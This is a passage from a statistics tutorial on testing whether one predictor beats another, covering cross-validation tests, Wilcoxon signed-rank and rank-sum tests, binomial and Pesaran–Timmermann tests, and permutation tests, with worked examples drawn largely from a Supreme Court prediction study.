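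### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich's 1998 paper proposed a test that reduces the overlap between training sets. The researcher splits the data into halves A and B, trains both predictors on A and tests them on B, then swaps the halves. The two training sets share no cases, although each half is training data in one round and test data in the other. Repeating this for five random splits gives five pairs of differences.

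Suppose the pairs, in percentage points, are (3, 1), (2, 4), (1, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 0). Half the squared difference within a pair estimates the variance, which gives 2, 2, 0.5, 2 and 4.5, with a mean of 2.2. The test divides the first difference of the first pair by the square root of that mean:

t = 3 / √2.2 = 2.02

With five degrees of freedom the threshold is 2.57, and the p-value is 0.10. The drawback is that the numerator uses only one of the ten differences. The same ten would have given a t of 1.35 and a p-value of 0.24 if the pair (2, 4) had come first.

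Ethem Alpaydin proposed a version in 1999 that uses all ten differences. It divides the sum of their squares, here 64, by twice the sum of the five variances, here 22. The result is 2.91, below its 5% threshold of 4.74. In the simulations by Zeng and colleagues, both versions kept the false positive rate at or below 5%, and Alpaydin's was better at detecting real differences.

### The split-half test

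Zeng and colleagues proposed a test called SHARP (split-half repeated) that estimates the correlation instead of assuming it.

1. Divide the cases at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Run K-fold cross-validation for both predictors within A, and average the fold differences into one number. Do the same within B.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with new random halves, for example 60 times with five folds.
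4. Average all the numbers to estimate the true difference.
5. Estimate σ² and ρ from the spread of the numbers, work out the standard error of the average, and divide the average by it.

The fifth step is possible because the two halves of one split have no cases in common. Their results are independent, so half the squared difference between them estimates σ². Halves from different splits share cases, so half the squared difference between their results estimates σ²(1 − ρ). If the first quantity averages 4 and the second averages 3, then σ² is 4 and ρ is 0.25. With J splits, the variance of the overall average is σ² × (1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J), so for 60 splits the standard error is √(4 × (1/120 + 0.246)), or 1.01. A lead of 1.5 points gives a ratio of 1.49 and a p-value of 0.14. A plain t-test on the same 120 numbers would have a standard error of about 0.16 and a t of 9.5.

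Zeng and colleagues estimate σ² and ρ together by maximum likelihood, assuming the true difference is zero, and compare the ratio with a normal distribution. The test assumes that the cases are independent, the averages are roughly normal, and the results from any two splits have the same correlation.

In the 420 scenarios, the split-half test kept false positives near 5%. When one predictor was better, the five-fold version detected the difference 28 percentage points more often than Dietterich's test, on average. The corrected t-test was less reliable. Its false positive rate was clearly above 5% in 44% of scenarios with repeated ten-fold cross-validation and in 19% with five folds. It did control false positives when Zeng and colleagues simulated the data differently, so its reliability depends on the kind of data.

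The split-half test trains each predictor on less data. With 1,000 cases and five folds in each half, each predictor trains on 400 cases, compared with 900 in ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. A learned predictor usually improves with more data, while a null baseline such as guessing the most common outcome barely does, so the test may understate the advantage the learned predictor would have if trained on the full dataset. Zeng and colleagues recommend the corrected t-test as an alternative when data are scarce.

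### The case for repeating cross-validation

Repeating cross-validation is still useful, because one division into folds is arbitrary and averaging over many gives a more stable accuracy estimate. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured this improvement as a sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score.

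Nadeau and Bengio assumed that the correlation between splits equals the test share. If so, with 20% of the data in each test set, the gain would be 2.8 after five splits, 4.2 after 20, and never more than 5. On simulated data, after 200 splits, Eve and colleagues found a gain of 4.8 for ridge regression, a stable linear method, almost exactly as the assumption predicts. But the gain was 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that draws random features each time it trains. On real medical images and customer reviews, the gain reached about 11 after only 20 splits.

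So the assumed correlation can be too high for methods whose results vary greatly between training runs, while the simulations by Zeng and colleagues include many cases where it was too low. The two results measure slightly different things, since Eve and colleagues studied the score of one method, whereas a test needs the correlation between differences. Their gain also covers only the noise from having few test cases, not variation in the quality of the trained predictor.

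Repeated splits can also reveal a weakness that a single split would miss. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from 3,000 reviews. XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher but sometimes failed badly, so BERT was slightly better on average. BERT ranked first in 24% of runs with a single split and in 56% when scores were averaged over 20 splits. A significance test within one cross-validation run detected such differences far less often, and adding splits did not change that at their sample sizes.

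### Why the Court study did not use folds

Random folds would not suit the Supreme Court data because the forest would train on votes from 1990 to predict votes from 1950. They could also put one justice's vote in the training set and a colleague's vote on the same case in the test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a medical equivalent, in which 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Repeating a split made at the wrong level gives a stable accuracy estimate, but for an easier prediction task.

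Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by training only on earlier terms, but the corrected t-test doesn't apply to their results because it assumes a fixed ratio of test to training cases and the same correlation between any two rounds. Their training set grew every term, and nearby terms are probably more alike than distant ones, so the corrections for serial correlation are the better choice.

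## Which Wilcoxon test suits two accuracy series?

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits two accuracy series over the same periods because it is designed for paired data. The Court study used Wilcoxon's rank-sum test, which is meant for two unrelated samples. Frank Wilcoxon proposed both tests in 1945 in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*, which opens by distinguishing unpaired measurements of two treatments from paired comparisons that give a series of differences. Both tests replace the measurements with their ranks, so very large values count for less than in a t-test.

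### The signed-rank test

The signed-rank test works on the paired differences:

1. Subtract the baseline's accuracy from the learned predictor's in each period.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest.
3. Add up the ranks of the negative differences and, separately, the ranks of the positive ones. The smaller total is the statistic W.

In the ten-year example from the t-test section, the learned predictor trailed the baseline in two years, by 1.2 and 2.1 points. These are the second and fourth smallest differences, so W = 2 + 4 = 6. The positive ranks add up to 49.

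Under the null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric around zero, so each rank is equally likely to belong to a win or a loss. Ten ranks allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of wins and losses, and the losing ranks total 6 or less in 14 of them. The one-sided p-value is 14/1,024, or 0.014, and the two-sided p-value is 0.027. The two-sided value falls between the t-test's 0.019 and the 0.109 from counting wins alone, because the signed-rank test uses the ranks of the differences but not their exact sizes.

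The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is resistant to outliers. When the lead in year 6 grew from 5 points to 25, the t-test's p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.12. The signed-rank p-value stayed at 0.027 because a lead of 5 points already had the highest rank.

The test needs a rule for periods in which the two predictors tie. Most software drops them, as Wilcoxon suggested. If the predictors had tied in ten further years, W would still be 6 and the p-value still 0.027, although the learned predictor would have led in only eight of 20 years. John Pratt's alternative ranks the zero differences with the others before discarding them, and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.033 with those ten ties.

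### The rank-sum test

The rank-sum test ignores which values belong to the same period. It ranks all the values from both samples together and adds up the ranks of one sample. In the example, the ranks of the learned predictor's ten accuracies total 113 out of 210, compared with an expected 105 if the two predictors did not differ.

Henry Mann and Donald Whitney later published an equivalent statistic, U, which is easier to interpret. U is the number of pairs, one value from each sample, in which the first sample's value is higher, with ties counting as half. Subtracting the smallest possible rank total, 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, from 113 gives U = 58, so the learned predictor's accuracy is higher in 58 of the 100 possible pairs.

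The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, and the test assumes that all 20 values are independent. Under these conditions, U has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(10 × 10 × 21/12) = 13.2. The observed U is 8 from its mean, so z = 8/13.2 = 0.60 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.55.

The same data therefore give p = 0.027 with the signed-rank test and p = 0.55 with the rank-sum test. Ten of the rank-sum test's 100 pairs compare the two predictors in the same year, and the learned predictor is more accurate in eight of them. The other 90 compare different years, such as the learned predictor's 56.8% in year 4 with the baseline's 74% in year 9. The learned predictor is more accurate in 50 of those, because accuracy varies much more between years than between predictors. The rank-sum test treats this variation as noise, even though the two predictors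 share it.

Wilcoxon's own example for the rank-sum test had unpaired runs. Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path* reworks his data on the percentage of flies killed in eight runs of each of two sprays. Nothing linked the third run of one spray to the third run of the other, so it made sense to compare every run of one with every run of the other. The rank totals were 91 and 45, so the first spray did better in 55 of 64 pairs, and the exact one-sided p-value is 0.0068.

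The cost of ignoring the pairing depends on the correlation between the two series. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, gives the formula for two results with the same standard deviation s and correlation r:

standard deviation of the difference = s × √(2(1 − r))

A test that assumes independence uses s√2 instead, which is too large by a factor of 1/√(1 − r). This factor is 1.41 at r = 0.5 and 2.24 at r = 0.8. Positive correlations are normal when two methods are run on the same test data. Yeh compared programs that find grammatical relations in sentences, such as subjects and objects. For two different methods trained on the same data, nine of ten correlations were between 0.29 and 0.53. For variants of a single method, all 40 were positive and 13 were at least 0.8.

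### The rank-sum results in the Court study

Katz and colleagues report these one-sided p-values for the forest's annual accuracy against the window baseline's.

| Prediction | Paired t-test | Rank-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases: Reverse or not | order of 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 |
| Votes: Reverse or not | order of 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001 |
| Votes: Affirm, Reverse or Other | order of 10⁻⁵⁸ | order of 10⁻³⁸ |

Katz and colleagues describe the two tests as a check under parametric and non-parametric assumptions, that is, with and without assuming a particular family of distributions, such as the normal. But the tests also differ in whether they use the pairing, and that difference can explain the whole gap between their results. The 0.03 for cases therefore does not necessarily mean that most of the t-test's evidence disappears once we stop assuming normality.

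We can check this with the 2015 notebook, *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, which reports the statistics themselves. For case accuracy over 64 terms, the paired t is 5.82 and the rank-sum z is 2.44, with a two-sided p-value of 0.015. For a modest difference in roughly normal data, z is close to the t of an unpaired test, so the ratio of the two statistics estimates Yeh's factor:

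5.82 / 2.44 = 2.39 = 1/√(1 − r), so r = 1 − 1/2.39² = 0.82

Ranking loses a little information, and allowing for that brings the estimate to about 0.81. The same calculation gives 0.78 for the 2017 result on cases, where t is about 4 and z is 1.88.

A correlation of about 0.8 is plausible. The notebook's baseline always predicted Reverse, and the forest predicted Reverse for 86% of the case records, so both accuracies rose and fell with the share of reversals in each term. The calculation doesn't rule out outliers, which would also affect the two tests differently. A signed-rank test on the same series would separate the effect of ranking from the effect of pairing, but neither the notebook nor the 2017 study includes one.

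Both tests are decisive on the three-way task because the forest's 11-point lead is large compared with the variation between terms. A p-value of order 10⁻³⁸ over about 200 terms corresponds to a z of about 12.9, so the forest's accuracy in a randomly chosen term beat the baseline's in another randomly chosen term about 87% of the time. In the notebook's case data, the figure is 63%.

### When the rank-sum test is too cautious or too lenient

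Hollander, Pledger and Lin (1974), in *Robustness of the Wilcoxon Test to a Certain Dependency Between Samples*, proved that the rank-sum test's false positive rate stays at or below the stated level in large samples if the pairs are positively quadrant dependent. This means that low values occur together in a pair at least as often as they would if the two series were independent, whatever cut-offs define "low".

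The rank-sum test can be extremely conservative when paired accuracies are positively correlated. For normal data with a correlation of 0.8 between the two series and independent periods, a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis only about twice in 100,000 tries. So pairing is no reason to doubt the Court study's significant rank-sum results, but a non-significant result is very weak evidence that two predictors are equally good.

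When the series are negatively correlated, the test instead rejects too often. At r = −0.5, the same nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of about 11%. Two predictors that lean toward opposite outcomes could produce such a correlation. The baseline that guesses the most common outcome in all past terms would still predict Affirm for the modern Court, whereas the forest mostly predicts Reverse there. A term with many reversals then raises the forest's accuracy and lowers the baseline's.

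Serial correlation also produces false positives. Pettitt and Siskind (1981) showed in *Effect of Within-Sample Dependence on the Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon Statistic* that dependence within a sample increases the variance of the rank-sum statistic. They studied blood samples from relatives, but neighbouring terms of a court raise the same problem.

In accuracy series, the effects of correlation between the series and serial correlation in their differences partly cancel. If the correlation between the series is 0.8, the variance of the difference is 0.2 times what the rank-sum test assumes. Serial correlation multiplies that variance by (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r is now the correlation between neighbouring differences. The combined factor is 1 at r = 0.67, and the rank-sum test remains cautious below that. A slow drift in the forest's lead could still push the factor above 1, since the drift considered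 for the notebook's data would increase the variance more than eightfold.

The signed-rank test lacks this protection because it uses paired differences, which remove the variation the two series share. Serial correlation affects it about as badly as it affects the paired t-test, so the Diebold–Mariano test is usually the better choice when neighbouring periods are related.

### What rank tests assume

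Many researchers choose a rank test because they believe it assumes nothing about the data. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, traces this belief to teaching. Of 25 statistics textbooks he reviewed, 18 describe non-parametric methods as making no assumptions of one kind or another, and only about half mention that the signed-rank test needs symmetric differences.

Suppose a learned predictor leads by about 1 point in 18 years and trails by about 9 points in the other two, so that its average lead is exactly zero. In the signed-rank test, the two losses have ranks 19 and 20, so W = 39, against an expected 105. The two-sided p-value is about 0.014, even though the t-statistic is zero. The signed-rank result reflects the predictor's lead in most years, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the predictor is more accurate on average.

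Urbano measured how often this matters in search engine research. He took 53,703 pairs of search systems from public evaluations and computed the skewness of their differences, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for symmetric data. The median skewness was about 0.5, and a quarter of the pairs had a skewness of about 1 or more. He then simulated differences with a true mean of zero, 100,000 times per setting, and counted how often each test rejected at the 5% level.

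| Number of differences | t-test, skewness 0.5 | Signed-rank, skewness 0.5 | t-test, skewness 1 | Signed-rank, skewness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| 500 | 5.1% | 15.6% | 5.1% | 45.2% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 84.1% | 5.0% | 100% |

When the differences are asymmetric, more data make the t-test more reliable, because the mean of many differences is close to normal, but they also make the signed-rank test more sensitive to the asymmetry. When the differences were heavy-tailed but symmetric, both tests kept their false positive rates close to 5% with 50 or more differences. Urbano concludes that search engine researchers should stop using the signed-rank test.

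Other simulations, by Javier Parapar and colleagues, had favoured the signed-rank test. Urbano attributes this to their generating both systems' scores from the same model. The differences between two interchangeable predictors are automatically symmetric, but a learned predictor and a null baseline are not interchangeable, so the symmetry needs its own justification. For example, a window baseline may nearly match the forest in stable decades but do much worse when the Court changes direction, which would give the forest many small leads and a few large ones.

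Urbano's argument is strongest for large samples. At 50 differences and typical skewness, a rate of 6.1% is acceptable in exchange for protection against outliers. With 200 terms the risk is larger, and the t-test is a better choice for claims about mean accuracy. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, notes that strict use of the signed-rank test would start with a test for symmetry, but that failing to reject symmetry doesn't prove it. The tutorial follows the common practice of skipping the check.

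When the differences are not symmetric, the signed-rank test concerns the pseudomedian, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. The pseudomedian is the natural estimate to report beside W. In the ten-year example it is 2.35 points, slightly above the mean lead of 2.1.

According to *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, the rank-sum test compares medians only if the two distributions have the same shape and differ by a shift. Otherwise, its null hypothesis is that a random value from one sample has a 50% chance of exceeding a random value from the other, and a difference in spread alone can produce a small p-value. The predictor more likely to score higher in such a comparison can also have the lower mean. For example, if a baseline scores 65% every year and a learned predictor scores 66% in nine years and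 50% in the tenth, the learned predictor scores higher in 90% of the pairs, but its mean accuracy is 64.4%.

The signed-rank test also requires the paired differences to be independent of each other, and ranking them doesn't make them so. *Position* (Oh, 2026) describes the test as a standard recommendation for comparing two models, and links the preference for non-parametric tests to the inflated error rates of t-tests on cross-validation folds. But switching to a signed-rank test on the same folds doesn't remove the overlap between training sets. The recommendation makes sense when each dataset contributes one difference and the datasets are unrelated.

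### The smallest p-value with few periods

Rank tests have few possible p-values when there are few periods. Five paired differences allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, so even if the learned predictor wins all five periods, the two-sided signed-rank p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and the test cannot be significant at the 5% level. With six wins out of six, the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. A one-sided test on five differences can reach 1/32, also 0.031, if the researcher fixed the direction in advance.

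The rank-sum test has a lower minimum p-value. With five values in each sample, there are 252 ways to assign the ten ranks, and complete separation gives a two-sided p-value of 2/252 = 0.0079. For samples of three and four, the minimum is 2/35 = 0.057. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* likewise states that seven values in total can never be significant. But the lower minimum doesn't make the rank-sum test more powerful on accuracy series. To reach 0.0079, the learned predictor's worst period would have to beat the baseline's best one. In the ten-year example, where the baseline ranges from 56% to 74%, that would take a lead of about 18 points.

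The paired t-test has no minimum p-value. Leads of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 points give a t of 28 and a p-value of about 0.00001, but the test assumes the differences are normally distributed, and five values are too few to confirm that. In Urbano's simulations with five differences, the t-test's false positive rate was 7% at a skewness of 1 and 14% at a skewness of 3, while the signed-rank test almost never rejected the null hypothesis.

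The same limit applies to averages over blocks of periods. The five two-year averages from the t-test section include one small loss, so W = 1 and the two-sided p-value is 4/32 = 0.125, compared with 0.037 from the t-test on those averages. The limit would hardly matter with twenty blocks of ten Court terms, where the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.000002.

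## What does a binomial test against a fair coin show?

A binomial test against a fair coin shows whether a predictor is right more than half the time by a wider margin than luck would produce. Its null hypothesis is that each case is an independent guess with a one-half probability of being right. The test uses only one predictor's per-case outcomes, so the coin is the only baseline.

### The exact calculation

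If a predictor has probability p of being right on each of n independent cases, the probability that it gets exactly k of them right is:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cases are right. For 8 right out of 10 there are 45 ways, each with probability 1/1,024 under a fair coin. The one-sided p-value is the sum of P(k) for the observed score and every higher one, which is why we counted all 56 outcomes with eight or more heads in the earlier coin-toss example.

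A fair coin gets at least 59 of 100 cases right with probability 0.044 and at least 58 right with probability 0.067, so 59 is the lowest score that is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. A predictor whose true accuracy is 60% would score 59 or higher about 62% of the time.

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, give a table of such thresholds for researchers who classify brain signals. For two classes and 100 cases, the table lists 58%. The software function used to produce it returns the score a predictor has to exceed, so a reader who counts 58 right as significant is accepting a p-value of 0.067. For 20 cases the table lists 70%, but the predictor needs 15 right, or 75%.

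The threshold falls as the number of cases grows, from 53.8% for 500 cases to 50.5% for the 28,080 cases in the Court study. With that many cases, nearly any predictor that does better than a coin will pass.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. On multiple-choice questions with four options in random order, guessing is right a quarter of the time, so the chance level p is 0.25 and the threshold for 100 questions is 33. The design of the questions makes this chance level a true constant, so the binomial test is the right tool here.

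### Unbalanced outcomes

Real outcomes rarely split evenly, so a predictor can beat a fair coin just by knowing which outcome is more common. Katz and colleagues' data summary lists 16,718 affirmances among 28,009 case outcomes, so always guessing Affirm would have been right 59.7% of the time. A fair coin would get about 14,000 right, with a standard deviation of 84, which puts the constant guess 32 standard deviations above the coin. The p-value is below 10⁻²⁰⁰, although the guess uses no information about any case. The same guess would have been wrong on 63% of cases in the 35 terms before the study.

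The stock market has the same problem because share prices rise more often than they fall. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, adapted TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, to predict whether a share price would be higher or lower after a given number of trading days. An early version appeared to be right 77.8% of the time, over about 45 test windows. If that was 35 right out of 45, the p-value against a fair coin is 0.0001.

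Cheung then recreated the test on a larger set of shares that the model had not trained on. At the 128-trading-day horizon, the rule "always up" was right on 70.4% of windows and the model on 62.6%. At the three shorter horizons, the model was right on 53% to 56% of windows, and "always up" beat it by 10 to 13 percentage points. Getting 35 out of 45 right has a p-value of 0.18 when tested against a coin that is right 70.4% of the time instead of a fair one.

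### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

Economists who forecast the direction of a change often use a test that allows for unbalanced outcomes. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, compare a predictor's accuracy with the accuracy it would have if its predictions were unrelated to the outcomes. The documentation of statsmodels, a statistics package for the Python language, gives the formulas for two outcomes. Let a be the share of cases with the first outcome, and b the share of cases in which the predictor guesses that outcome:

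expected accuracy = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

S = (accuracy − expected accuracy) / √(v − w)

v = expected accuracy × (1 − expected accuracy) / n

w = [(2a − 1)² × b(1 − b) + (2b − 1)² × a(1 − a)] / n

The term w corrects for estimating a and b from the same data. If predictions and outcomes are independent, S follows a standard normal distribution in large samples.

Suppose 60 of 100 cases end in Affirm. A predictor guesses Affirm 70 times and is right on 66 cases. The expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Then v is 0.00248, w is 0.00047, and S is 0.12/0.0449 = 2.67, with a one-sided p-value of 0.004. A fair-coin test on the same 66 right answers would give a p-value of 0.0009.

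For a constant guess, b is 1, so the expected accuracy equals the actual accuracy and v equals w. S is then 0/0, which is undefined, so a constant guess can never pass.

With two outcomes, S² equals the usual chi-squared statistic for independence in a two-by-two table. With three or more outcomes, the two tests differ because predictions can be related to outcomes in ways that don't produce more correct answers. Pesaran and Timmermann's null hypothesis concerns only the correct answers, and they show that independence implies this hypothesis but not the reverse.

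A predictor can pass the test and still be less accurate than a constant guess. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases end in Affirm, and a predictor guesses Affirm half the time and is right on 58% of cases. Its expected accuracy by chance is 50% and S is 5.2, which is very strong evidence that its predictions contain information about the outcomes. But always guessing Affirm would have been right on 60%.

On the Court data, the window baseline passes the test easily even though it makes the same guess for every case in a term. The forest was right on 50% of the reversals and 83% of the other cases, and the baseline on 47% and 81%. Both predicted Reverse about 30% of the time, so both have an expected accuracy of about 54%, and S is about 60 for the forest and 50 for the baseline. The baseline's score comes from following changes in the reversal rate across two centuries. To measure how well a predictor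 distinguishes individual cases, we would have to compute the observed and expected accuracy within each term and combine the differences. *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023) pools the test in a similar way across several economic series.

### The coin in the Court study

Katz and colleagues say their binomial test compares the model with a "fairly"-weighted coin flip (their quotation marks). They report a p-value of order 10⁻¹⁹ for cases and approximately zero for votes. But the p-value for cases is far too large for a fair coin. Getting 70.2% of 28,080 cases right by fair coin flips would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too small for most software to represent and would be printed as zero.

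*Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, a 2015 notebook by the same authors, contains the code for an earlier version of the test. The code uses the baseline's accuracy on the same cases, about 64%, as the null probability instead of one half, and gives a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The published p-value fits the same procedure. Using the window baseline's accuracy, 67.5%, as the null probability gives a p-value of about 10⁻²², and using 67.7% gives 10⁻¹⁹. Rounding in the published accuracies could explain part of the remaining gap. The p-values for votes don't help settle this because they would be too small to print under either null.

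So the "fairly" weighted coin is probably one weighted to match the window baseline. Katz and colleagues introduce all three tests as comparisons with the window baseline at M = 10, which supports this reading, but they don't state the null probability. The inference therefore rests mainly on the size of the p-value and the earlier code. It is also consistent with their argument that few legal experts would accept an unweighted coin as a null model. If this reading is right, the published test is more demanding than a fair-coin test, and its result is more informative than the description suggests.

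### Treating the baseline's score as a constant

Using the baseline's accuracy as the null probability causes two errors. The 67.5% was measured on a sample of cases, and another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The test doesn't account for this uncertainty, so it is too lenient. The two predictors were also scored on the same cases, so they tend to be right and wrong together, and the difference between their scores varies less than it would if the scores were unrelated. Ignoring this correlation makes the test too cautious.

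We can compare two variances to see which error is larger. With null probability p₀, the binomial test assumes that each case contributes a variance of p₀(1 − p₀). In a paired comparison, each case contributes a difference of +1 if only the learned predictor is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. If the two are equally accurate, the variance of that difference is the share of discordant cases, meaning cases that exactly one of them gets right.

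Suppose a baseline scores 70% on 1,000 cases and a learned predictor scores 73%. The binomial test assumes a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per case, so the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.21/1,000), or 1.45 points. The lead is 2.07 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.019. This p-value is correct only if about 21% of the cases are discordant, meaning that exactly one of the two predictors is right.

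| Share of discordant cases | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 points | 3.0 | 0.001 |
| 21% | 1.45 points | 2.07 | 0.019 |
| 40% | 2.00 points | 1.5 | 0.067 |

The two errors cancel when the correlation between the predictors' correctness across examples is 0.5. The binomial test rejects the null too rarely if the correlation is higher and too often if it is lower.

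In the 2015 notebook, about 14% of the records were discordant, but the binomial test assumes a share of p₀(1 − p₀), about 23%, so it was too cautious. For the 2017 study, the binomial test assumes 22%, but the accuracies on reversals and other cases are compatible with any discordant share from about 3% to 60%. The published p-value of 10⁻¹⁹ corresponds to a lead of about 9 standard errors. Even if 60% of cases were discordant, the lead would be about 5.4 standard errors, with a p-value of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸. Accounting for pairing alone therefore can't overturn the result, although dependence between cases could weaken it much more.

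### The "no information rate" in caret

Many researchers run this kind of test without choosing to, because caret, a popular R package, prints the result automatically. Its source code, in Debian's *confusionMatrix.R*, runs a one-sided binomial test. The null probability is the share of the most common class in the test data, which caret calls the "no information rate".

The caret manual page *Measuring Performance* has an example with 1,000 simulated cases, of which 804 belong to Class 2. The model classifies 846 correctly. The output gives an accuracy of 0.846, a no information rate of 0.804 and a p-value of 0.00034.

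The baseline always predicts Class 2, so the model disagrees with it only on the 324 cases (32.4%) where the model predicts Class 1. The model is right on 183 of those and wrong on 141. The binomial test assumes a variance of 0.804 × 0.196 = 0.158 per case, about half the true variance. If we treat the 324 disagreements as fair coin tosses, the probability of 183 or more wins is about 0.011, over 30 times the printed p-value. The result is still significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

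The same output has a p-value labelled "Mcnemar's Test", which is below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. McNemar's test can compare two predictors, but caret uses it to compare the model's own two kinds of error (141 cases wrongly assigned to Class 1 and 13 wrongly assigned to Class 2). The tiny p-value shows that the model predicts Class 1 too often, not that it beats the baseline.

### Nine votes in one case

The binomial test also assumes that its observations are independent, but votes on the same case are not. In the 2015 notebook, the forest predicted that all nine justices would vote to reverse in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, and five did. A uniform prediction like this gets four or five votes right when the Court splits 5–4, but nine or none when the justices are unanimous, which makes the errors cluster.

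The design effect introduced earlier measures how much this clustering reduces the effective sample size. It depends on ρ, the correlation between the correctness of two votes in the same case, which we can work out for ten invented cases with nine votes each. Five are unanimous, and the forest gets all nine votes right in four of them and none in the fifth. The other five split 5–4, and it gets five votes right in each. It is right on 61 of 90 votes. The number of correct votes per case has a variance of 7.69, but with independent votes it would be 9 × 0.678 × 0.322 = 1.97. The design effect is 7.69/1.97 = 3.9, so ρ is 0.36. If the real data were similar, the study's 246,775 votes would carry about as much information as 63,000 independent ones.

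The largest possible design effect from this source is 9, when all the votes in a case are right or wrong together, and it would divide the test statistic by three. The forest's lead on votes is more than 40 standard errors under the binomial test, so it would still be more than 13 standard errors after this correction.

Clustering of cases within terms is a greater threat to the case-level result. If the correlation within terms were 0.05, as in the earlier illustration, the lead would shrink from 9 standard errors to 3.2, and the p-value would rise from 10⁻¹⁹ to 0.0007. We don't know the true correlation, but the paired t-test gives a rough check because it measures the variation between terms directly. Its statistic on the same comparison is about 4, which suggests that the real variance is about (9/4)² ≈ 5 times what the binomial test assumes. This estimate is approximate because the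 t-test gives every term equal weight and the early terms, which have few cases, are noisy.

### Cross-validated accuracy

A binomial test also gives wrong p-values for cross-validated accuracy, because the folds share training data. To measure the error, Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, trained classifiers on random features and random labels, so there was nothing to learn. They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting and counted how often a binomial test was significant at the 5% level.

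| Cross-validation scheme | Binomial test, 100 cases | Binomial test, 30 cases | Label-permutation test, both sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one case out | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 folds, repeated 10 times | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 5 folds, repeated 10 times | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 folds, repeated 10 times | 0% | 1% | 5% |

The binomial test is too lenient with many folds and too strict with two. Its false positive rate also depends on the type of classifier and the number of features. In a separate experiment with a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes, the false positive rate of the leave-one-out scheme fell from 13% with 40 features to 2% with 10,000. No single correction would therefore fix the test. When Noirhomme and colleagues applied the trained classifier to a separate set of cases, the scores followed the binomial distribution, and they consider the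 test perfectly valid there.

The error can affect medical conclusions. Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed a study that used brain recordings to find out whether 16 patients who had survived a coma could follow instructions. The patients tried to answer questions by counting spoken words. With 14 trials of four options each, 7 right answers are significant under a binomial test with a chance level of 25% (p = 0.038). Three patients had 7, 7 and 8 right. Their p-values under the label-permutation test were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.03, so only the third result was still significant. In a second study, a classifier used brain scans to separate 14 Parkinson's patients from 15 healthy people with 62% accuracy, which was below the binomial threshold of 66% but significant under the permutation test.

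*The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* reports simulations of brain scans with no real difference between two conditions, using cross-validation that left out one block of measurements at a time. With 15 blocks, a binomial test found no significant difference in any of 1,000 datasets, although about 50 false positives were expected. When each block was tested ten times and every repetition was counted as a new case, the test greatly overstated the significance. Repetition has a similar effect on the paired t-test.

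Researchers still use the binomial threshold. Combrisson and Jerbi recommend it for cross-validated accuracies, alongside permutation tests. They classified pure noise and found that accuracies of 70% or more can occur by chance in small samples, so a binomial threshold is better than comparing the score with 50%. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, a study of brain–computer interfaces, follows their method for most of its results, but compares the average accuracy over all participants with a threshold based on one person's number of trials. This threshold is too high because an average over many people varies less than one person's score.

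### Shuffling the labels

The label-permutation test replaces the binomial distribution with one that we generate from the data:

1. Measure the predictor's accuracy with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels at random among the cases, and repeat the whole procedure, including the training and every fold.
3. Do this many times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffles with an accuracy at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

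If 31 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real accuracy, the p-value is 32/1,000 = 0.032. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

The shuffled datasets have the same class balance, folds and overlap between training sets as the real one, so the test accounts for all three. A constant guess of Affirm would score 59.7% in every shuffle of the Court's outcomes, so its p-value would be 1, compared with less than 10⁻²⁰⁰ against a fair coin. The main drawback is computing time. Noirhomme and colleagues had to train about 50 million classifiers for one set of 1,000 simulated datasets.

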